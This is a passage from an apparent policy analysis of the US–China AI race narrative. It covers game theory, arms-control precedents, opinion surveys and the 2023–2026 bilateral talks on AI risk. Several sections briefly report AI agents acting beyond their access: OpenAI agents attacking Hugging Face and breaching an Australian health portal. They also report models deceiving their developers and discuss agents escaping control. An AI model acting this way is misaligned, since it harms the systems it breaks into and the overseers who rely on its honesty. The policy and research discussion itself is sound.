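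Talk of an AI race can also support regulation, including strict forms such as export controls. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden both warned of the dangers of AI without safeguards and insisted that America must lead China. Democrats in Congress have similarly argued that well-designed rules would strengthen American leadership. Whether the race narrative weakens regulation therefore depends on whether politicians believe that safety measures slow a country down.

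### The words may only describe the conflict

A sceptic can accept the game and still deny that language matters, since each government has plenty of other evidence about its rival, such as China's announced goal of AI leadership and US restrictions on chip sales. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that race rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy". If Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 40 percent because of American actions, friendlier speeches won't raise it to 67 percent. And if the payoff from racing alone really would be 5, an official who says so is telling the truth, and softer language would only mislead the negotiators.

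This objection defeats the argument about trust to the extent that officials judge each other by conduct, but it is weaker against the argument about the prize. Officials can see chip controls, but nobody has seen what superintelligence would do for the country that built it first. Officials therefore have to rely on other people's descriptions, and an exaggerated one could do a lot of damage to cooperation.

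The objection also does little to weaken the arguments about politics and regulation. A genuine conflict with China doesn't justify attacking a senator for sitting beside Chinese scientists, or show that banning state AI laws would help the United States win. Companies that want lighter rules would have their own reasons for citing China whether the conflict was large or small.

The rivalry and the rhetoric can also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the American narrative takes hold. A later observer would see a real race and might conclude that the narrative had been accurate all along. Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of rivalry and rhetoric in experiments.

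### Arms control during the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union reached major agreements while treating each other as enemies. They signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and in 1987 he signed a treaty under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States also shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this information did not require trusting Moscow, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

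The record of Cold War arms control suggests that verification matters more for compliance than a friendly atmosphere. The superpowers joined the Biological Weapons Convention during the détente of the 1970s, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it by running a huge biological weapons programme. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, by contrast, had inspectors on site.

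The comparison shows that hostile language does not make agreement impossible, and that governments can cooperate with little trust if they can check what the other side does. It also refutes the stronger form of the argument that hostile language makes cooperation politically risky for leaders, because a leader with a hawkish reputation can sign a treaty that a dovish one could not.

The US–Soviet missile treaty does not show that Reagan's hostile rhetoric was harmless. He had softened his tone by 1984, and the treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Nobody knows whether the two sides would have agreed sooner with less hostility.

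Two differences also limit the comparison with AI. First, Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that people's assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. The second difference concerns the prize, because the race narrative holds that somebody can win at AI, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war. The Cold War record therefore doesn't refute the argument about the prize.

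Permissive action links are the more useful precedent, because one country can share a safety technique without giving up its lead. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share methods of keeping AI under control in the same way, even if they can't agree on limits. But some methods might also make the recipient's models more capable, so a government would be more reluctant to share them.

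### Pressure may bring a rival to the table

Supporters of a hard line can argue that China will negotiate seriously only if refusing would hurt it. The 2025 trade of Nvidia chips for rare earths fits this view, and the game supports it too. Suppose American pressure means China gets 1 instead of 2 when both countries race. Racing would then be less attractive, so China would restrain its laboratories if it thought the chance of American restraint was at least 1/2, instead of 2/3.

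The same pressure could make the United States less willing to restrain itself. If the stronger side's payoff from a mutual race rose from 2 to 3, the United States would need a 3/4 chance of Chinese restraint before it held back. Aschenbrenner's plan is the extreme case, since the United States would wait to negotiate until its victory was clear. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that a victorious American government would care enough about safety to offer a good deal.

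A government can apply pressure by tightening chip controls without announcing that it wants global dominance. Harsh rhetoric might help if it convinced Beijing that Washington would keep the controls in place, but it could also convince Beijing that Washington would keep them no matter what China agreed to. An offer to ease specific controls in return for specific safety measures would give China a clearer reason to negotiate.

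The objection shows that restraint need not rest on goodwill, since a government may hold back simply because racing would leave it worse off. But the objection fails if the prize for racing alone is large enough. If Chinese leaders believed that racing while the United States held back had a payoff of 5, they would race at any level of trust, unless American pressure made a mutual race worse for China than holding back while the United States raced.

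## What surveys and experiments show about framing

Researchers can test part of the argument about hostile framing by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the US–China rivalry and comparing their answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the text. Very few researchers have done this for AI, and the most direct test dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

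### The American experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm YouGov. Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing else. Everyone else also read one of three short articles:

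- The nationalist article said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks article warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand, which could cause catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk saying that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
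- The common-humanity article had the same warning about accidents but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought people could also use it for good.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so that it does not fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. Common safety standards were one of the examples of cooperation.

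The average scores below run from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement and leave out people who answered "I don't know".

| Article | Respondents | Agreed with military investment | Average score | Agreed with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49.4% | 0.62 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 493 | 46.1% | 0.43 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
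| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 0.61 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

The nationalist article had little effect. Its readers supported military investment slightly less than the control group did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only the war-risks article had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment.

Zhang and Dafoe wrote that the war-risks article reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", which is easy to misread because the share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The average score fell by 0.19 points, about 31 percent of the control group's average. The 27 percent may be a proportional fall in the average score or a slip for 0.27 points on the scale, but the published answers don't reproduce either exactly. In their summary, they say that the article "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

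Even this effect could be due to chance, because it is one of six comparisons with the control group (three articles, each tested on two statements). The common-humanity article included the same warning about accidents but barely changed support for investment, so if the war-risks effect is real, it may depend on Musk's remark about a world war.

The results on cooperation are more relevant to the claim that hostile framing reduces cooperation. Readers of the nationalist article gave cooperation an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.55 in the control group. Critics of the race narrative would predict a lower score, but with about 430 usable answers in each group, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest real effect.

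Another limit of the design is that the control group also read about an arms race, so no group saw a description of the two countries without one. One more nationalist article seems to add very little when people already have a race in mind, but the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who would otherwise not have thought of it.

### Military investment and cooperation as separate questions

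Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that support for one always went with opposition to the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among readers of the war-risks article, so the article may have led a few more people to think they had to choose between the two policies.

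This complicates the claim about framing. If people regard military investment and cooperation as separate matters, a speech that makes them more hawkish about military investment need not make them less willing to cooperate. But the answers may not show that people see the two as separate, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Their agreement with both statements could hide a conflict that other respondents did see.

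Later polls suggest that most Americans support both export controls on chips and a narrow agreement with China on AI weapons. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite two polls from autumn 2023 by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that campaigns for more cautious AI development. In one, 59 percent supported a US–China agreement to ban AI in drone warfare and 20 percent did not. In the other, 71 percent disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

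Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various problems. Respondents gave the highest average likelihood, 48 percent, to cooperation on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and the lowest, 40 percent, to cooperation on stopping AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. The gap is modest, but it fits the view that frontier risks are an easier subject for US–China talks than human rights.

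### Who should regulate AI, in seven countries

A much larger experiment from December 2025 covers four BRICS members. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied, a method called conjoint design that lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a balanced summary of the benefits and risks of each.

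Safety mattered most to respondents. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, roughly four times the advantage of international over national regulation. Respondents in every country surveyed leaned towards safety, although the effect in China was not statistically significant.

Countries differed more on whether regulation should be national or international. People in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation, as did people in Germany and the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

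The answers from Brazil, India and South Africa give some support to China's claim that developing countries want a say in global rules. They give much less support to any particular Chinese proposal, because "international" regulation could mean a UN body, an agreement among democracies or WAICO. India's public, for example, favours international regulation, but its government was not among the first 37 signatories of WAICO's agreement.

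Chinese respondents' preference for national regulation fits their government's written emphasis on sovereignty better than its campaign for a new world organisation. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the Chinese and American results with findings on trade and the environment, where public preferences also follow a country's competitive position. By that explanation, people in the two leading AI powers are wary of international rules because their countries have a lead to protect. Hearing so much about an AI race may also have made them wary. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't have participants read either an article about the race or a neutral alternative.

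Respondents preferred international over national regulation most strongly for military AI. Both UN resolutions of 2024 and the BRICS leaders' statement from Rio exclude military uses, the area where the public in these countries most wants international rules.

### How wording changes American answers

American polls about the AI race with China appear to contradict one another because they ask different questions. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). RAND asked 2,000 people a similar question in spring 2025 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Neither organisation mentioned any possible drawbacks of leading.

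Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 another polling firm, Change Research, had 2,702 registered voters choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. AIPI also asked 1,040 people to choose between caution and speed in a June 2024 poll published by TIME.

Two more polls compare views on AI with and without mention of a rival. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports views on the speed of AI development before and after a question about China becoming the world leader. In a survey described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, asked 3,128 adults about AI weapons, first in general and then if another country was building them.

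| Poll | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Importance of US leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very important |
| RAND, 2025 | The same, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Change Research, 2026 | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| AIPI, 2024 | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans for care |
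| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | Fastest possible development, before and after a question about China | From 19% to 33% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US development of AI weapons, before and after mention of another country building them | From 39% to 53% |

RAND's survey question doesn't support its conclusion that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority", because respondents could rate leadership highly without giving up anything for it. When Change Research asked voters to choose, most preferred safety. But in an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development.

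Wording also partly explains the cautious answers. AIPI described its careful option as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose. The option also combined safety with national security, so someone worried mainly about China could choose it. Another poll came from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers and organisations that want protection from AI companies. It found more support for guardrails and copyright than for the view that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

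The result from America's New Majority Project looks most like an effect of the race narrative, since 14 percent of respondents moved towards faster development after the poll mentioned the Chinese threat. But the poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked again made them think the pollster wanted a different one. Even after the prompt, two-thirds did not choose the fastest option.

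Gallup found a shift of the same size, 14 points, but it is less relevant to hostile language because people can reasonably respond to a rival building weapons, however politely anyone describes it. The Axios headline names China, but the shift it reports came from a question about "another country", so the survey can't show whether China causes more alarm than, say, Russia would.

In RAND's analysis, people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, calmer language from officials about AI would change little while the two countries argue about trade and Taiwan.

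Making people more aware of danger may not produce restraint either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI was beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. They may want their own armed forces to have a technology they fear in other hands. This is a correlation, so it doesn't contradict the drop in support that Zhang and Dafoe found after a warning about war. But it suggests that warning people about AI could lead some of them to want their own armed forces to use it more.

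### What students at two elite Chinese universities think

Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. They asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 60.7 percent disagreed while about 26 percent agreed. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential careers, so the students' views may matter more for future policy than those of a random sample of Chinese adults.

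Answers to this question are weaker evidence of support for cooperation than they appear. A student could disagree because they expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do, or could think cooperation necessary but be unwilling to give up much for it. The students were reluctant to slow AI development. Only 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. In a 2023 American YouGov poll that Corvino and Li cite for comparison, 58 to 61 percent supported a pause, depending on the wording. Only 17 percent of the students thought AI could threaten the human race.

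Political pressure might also have affected the answers. Respondents submitted their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that people in an authoritarian state may give the answer they think is safe. They single out the question on cooperation, on which most students took the government's side, as having political implications. The answers about the pause are perhaps more informative, because Beijing had no well-known position for students to repeat.

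### Who proposes a text, and who has to decide

None of these surveys strictly tests bloc framing. A strict test would require an experiment in which people read the same AI proposal, but some are told that it comes from China and others that it comes from the United States or the UN. No such experiment appears to have been published, so nobody can say how much support the Global AI Governance Initiative loses among Americans because it is Chinese and how much because of its content.

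*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zhang and Zu, is the closest study, though it concerns products. Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans and varied who owned it. Respondents were more willing to encourage the use of advanced technology from their own country (an average score of 3.5) than from a friendly country (2.9) or a foreign competitor (2.6). However, the poster's statistical model shows less support for technology owned by a friendly country than by a competitor, which conflicts with those averages. The survey was a pilot for a planned study of 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, and it would be unwise to rely on its results before that study is done. People also have reasons to distrust a rival's software, such as spying, that don't apply to a published proposal they can read for themselves.

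*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which 42 people estimated the likelihood of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have raised their estimates, contrary to the usual worry that conflict framing reduces cooperation. But the sample was tiny and came from a single online community, and a person can expect cooperation without wanting it.

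No published experiment appears to have tested whether race framing changes officials' judgement, and the role-playing games of Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test this either. Lundgren and Tallberg analysed "elite" respondents separately, defining them as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. These respondents put less weight on safety than others did but had much the same views on national and international regulation. The group includes professionals outside government, such as well-paid dentists, and diplomats might well think differently.

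### From public opinion to government policy

Public opinion polls, however accurate, are weak evidence of what governments will do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation by companies, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. If the US government followed its voters on AI, it would already regulate more strictly. Companies that lobby on AI follow the subject every day, while most voters choose a president for other reasons.

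Many people also have no settled view for a government to follow. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was ahead in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent were not sure. About 13 percent of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents answered "I don't know" to each statement. Such opinions can shift with the wording of a question, but officials who read intelligence reports on Chinese laboratories are unlikely to change their minds because of a few sentences in a survey.

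Officials might still be more sensitive to framing than the public because they hear far more of it. A survey respondent reads one article and answers a minute later, while an adviser in Washington or Beijing may spend a decade among colleagues who all take the AI race for granted, so a weak effect in a survey doesn't rule out a strong one over such a career. Officials also have to guess what the other government will do. Those guesses are central to the argument about trust, but most of these surveys don't cover them.

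National averages can also mislead, since governments listen most to their own supporters. According to Pew, 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. President Trump therefore has more reason to talk about winning than the national figure of 43 percent implies. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so the link between public opinion and policy is even weaker in China.

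Public opinion mainly affects how politically risky it is to propose talks. Polls offer little sign that voters are so hostile to safety rules or to cooperation that they would punish any contact with Chinese experts, though the attacks on Senator Sanders could give politicians that impression. Distrust is a bigger obstacle. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. A president would find such an agreement much easier to defend if it let Americans check what Chinese laboratories were doing.

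## US–China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, the United States and China have taken a shared position on who decides to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI, and made a plan to warn each other about serious AI incidents. No agreement between them lets either country check what the other's AI laboratories are doing. Both countries were restricting each other's access to technology throughout this period, so the talks are also a rough test of whether hostility prevents cooperation.

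### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Both governments said after the meeting that they would hold official talks on AI, and the US said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. The US had tightened its export controls on chips a month earlier. Biden said at his news conference after the meeting that he still considered Xi a dictator, but the two governments kept their plan for talks.

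US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science, industry and planning ministries and the internet regulator. In Geopolitechs' view, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

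After the talks, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022, but China's agreement was new. The commitment is narrow. It would not stop either country from using AI to interpret radar data, for example, and a leader with ten minutes to act might accept an AI warning of incoming missiles without question. Neither government can verify the other's compliance, but neither has much reason to break the commitment, because an accidental launch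 would be a disaster for both.

### Trade negotiators take over

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than a year, resuming with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The visit was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments.

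Different officials now ran the talks. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported plans for a September meeting, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American team. It would be the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written soon after the May summit, the trade teams were a practical choice because they already met often and their channel had proved fairly stable. The analysis also predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls.

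Using trade negotiators for AI talks has drawbacks. They are used to exchanging concessions, so they could withhold a safety measure that would benefit both countries until the other side makes a trade concession, such as buying more soybeans. They also need help from people who understand how developers test AI models.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the talks had gone well, according to the Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese summary in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic and trade consultations. Xi arrived in the United States three days later for a state visit.

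### One agreement in two texts

At the end of the visit, each government published its own version of what they had agreed on AI. The American version is in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes. The Chinese version is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

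| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

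"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. If officials took the term in its older sense, of systems far more capable than any person, they might have nothing to report through the channel. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported, and kept its own. The difference has been harmless so far, and it let each government describe the dialogue at home in the terms it preferred.

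Both versions commit the governments to exchange views, and neither mentions limits on AI development. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This could also matter for AI, since an attack by a runaway system might at first look like an attack by the other country's military.

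Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Washington rejects a central UN role, but its officials had told the Security Council they wanted something close to a bilateral exchange without binding rules.

### What counts as an incident

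The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

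Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

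Under Triolo's threshold, Washington would have told Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, even though both companies involved were American, but under Chan's it might not have, because no hospital or power grid failed. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. That breach would also fall outside Triolo's threshold, because it happened in a third country, although Beijing would have good reason to want to know about it.

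A low threshold would produce many warnings, some of them embarrassing, and officials might start to ignore them. If the threshold were high, neither government would warn the other until the damage was done. The governments could avoid both problems by having technical staff exchange routine reports and telling ministers only about serious cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

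Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents best, because a government that ordered an attack will not report it. The channel could still help after an attack by criminals. If criminals used a Chinese model to disable an American port, Beijing could quickly say that it was not responsible and help trace the attackers. American officials could more easily judge whether to believe Beijing if earlier warnings through the channel had proved accurate.

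Neither government can report incidents that its own companies hide from it. Triolo said that both would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues more broadly that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

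### Bessent's promises and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems", but warned against illusions because American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. Yeni Şafak reported that he had earlier mentioned protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. He was more specific about these frontier risks than either official text.

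Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips they had been renting in data centres abroad. Bessent's department, the Treasury, had helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The same day, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. According to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, the spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, but said the two governments were still in touch about the coming summit.

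Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons. However, Bessent described the agreement's scope in three ways, first as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", and later as launching a "major military operation".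 A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but probably not the others. Human "involvement" is also weaker than control, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved.

The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, and China had already called for human control of weapon systems at all times in its June 2026 white paper. Beijing may well agree with the principle, but until it confirms the wording, Bessent's account is an American description of a private conversation, and other governments cannot hold China to it.

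The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, with their trade teams again handling the preparations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The article counts the September meeting in New York as the first round, but Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, calls the November talks the first. A meeting on the 27th would fulfil the promise in both texts. Experts told VOA that the meeting could succeed without a sweeping agreement if each side shared information about recent incidents, its safety practices and its assessment of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this discussion of risk the "low-hanging fruit".

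### What rivals can safely share

Sharing "best practices" could help a rival build stronger systems, so both governments have to decide what to withhold. Two research papers from 2025 address this problem in different ways.

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past and how the US and China already cooperate on AI. They then assess types of safety research by the risks of sharing them. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general or help the rival catch up. It might also expose sensitive information, such as how a laboratory trains its models, or give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in software that both would use.

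They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification researchers look for ways to confirm a claim about an AI system without requiring its developer to hand it over. For example, an American inspector might confirm, without seeing the model, that a Chinese data centre had not run any training above an agreed size. Protocols are agreed procedures, and the incident channel needs several of them. One country could warn the other that an agent had escaped, list the addresses it was using and explain how to block it, while revealing very little about how the developer built it.

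Testing, which Bessent put on the agenda, needs more care. The two countries could safely compare how long they test a model before release, or who has the authority to stop a release. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be riskier, because the questions and correct answers could teach somebody how to make one. Sharing test results would also show each government how capable the other's models were.

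In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries for overlap in the risks they describe and the ways they propose to manage them. They read the documents in their original languages and used categories adapted from an archive of AI governance texts. They found shared concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems, and shared support for involving many kinds of organisation in governance and for using AI to improve safety.

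This method finds subjects that officials can raise without offending anyone, which is useful for a first meeting. But similar wording can hide different aims. A Chinese regulator may want transparency so that the state can supervise what an algorithm promotes, while an American one may want it so that customers can challenge a refused loan. The documents also contain little evidence of what either government would give up. The safest subjects to discuss may therefore have little to do with the most dangerous systems. Incident reporting looks promising because both countries worry about reliability and because it depends more on procedures than on secrets.

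### The scientists' dialogues

American and Chinese scientists have discussed frontier AI risks in more detail than their governments have. The best-known series of talks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together senior researchers from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

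In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators about its abilities or its compliance with the other lines. In Venice that September, participants called for international emergency preparedness, for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, after tests showed some models deceiving their developers.

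These statements do not bind any government, which partly explains why they are so specific. Chinese participants have signed them without obvious punishment, so Beijing evidently tolerates the discussion. The governments' own texts do not include any of the five red lines as rules. The Venice participants asked for emergency preparedness two years before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, but this does not show that the request influenced either government.

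The third China–US "Track 1.5" dialogue, a format that brings together officials and non-officials, took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies and think tanks took part alongside Americans from organisations such as the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda. Chinese officials could use the talks to try out ideas a month before the Washington summit without committing their government to them.

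### Words and controls against results

If hostile language or policy prevented cooperation, the two governments should have made progress in calmer periods and stalled in tense ones. The table lists each step in the talks alongside the language and restrictions of the time.

| Step | American language | American controls | Chinese language and measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden calls Xi a dictator | Tighter chip controls in October | October's Global AI Governance Initiative attacks "exclusive groups" | Promise of official talks |
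| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Loss of some licences to sell to Huawei, a week earlier | Protest against US restrictions | One exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Call for an AGI "Manhattan Project", three days later | New chip controls in December | Ban on selling some critical minerals to the US in December | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| 2025 | "Winning the Race" | H20 chips blocked, then allowed | Limits on rare earths | No official AI talks |
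| Beijing, May 2026 | Attacks on Senator Sanders that spring | Licensed sales of the H200, a better chip | White paper in June condemns "tech wars" | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | Controls on two Anthropic models in June | State media denounce a "Cold War playbook" | SI Dialogue and incident channel |
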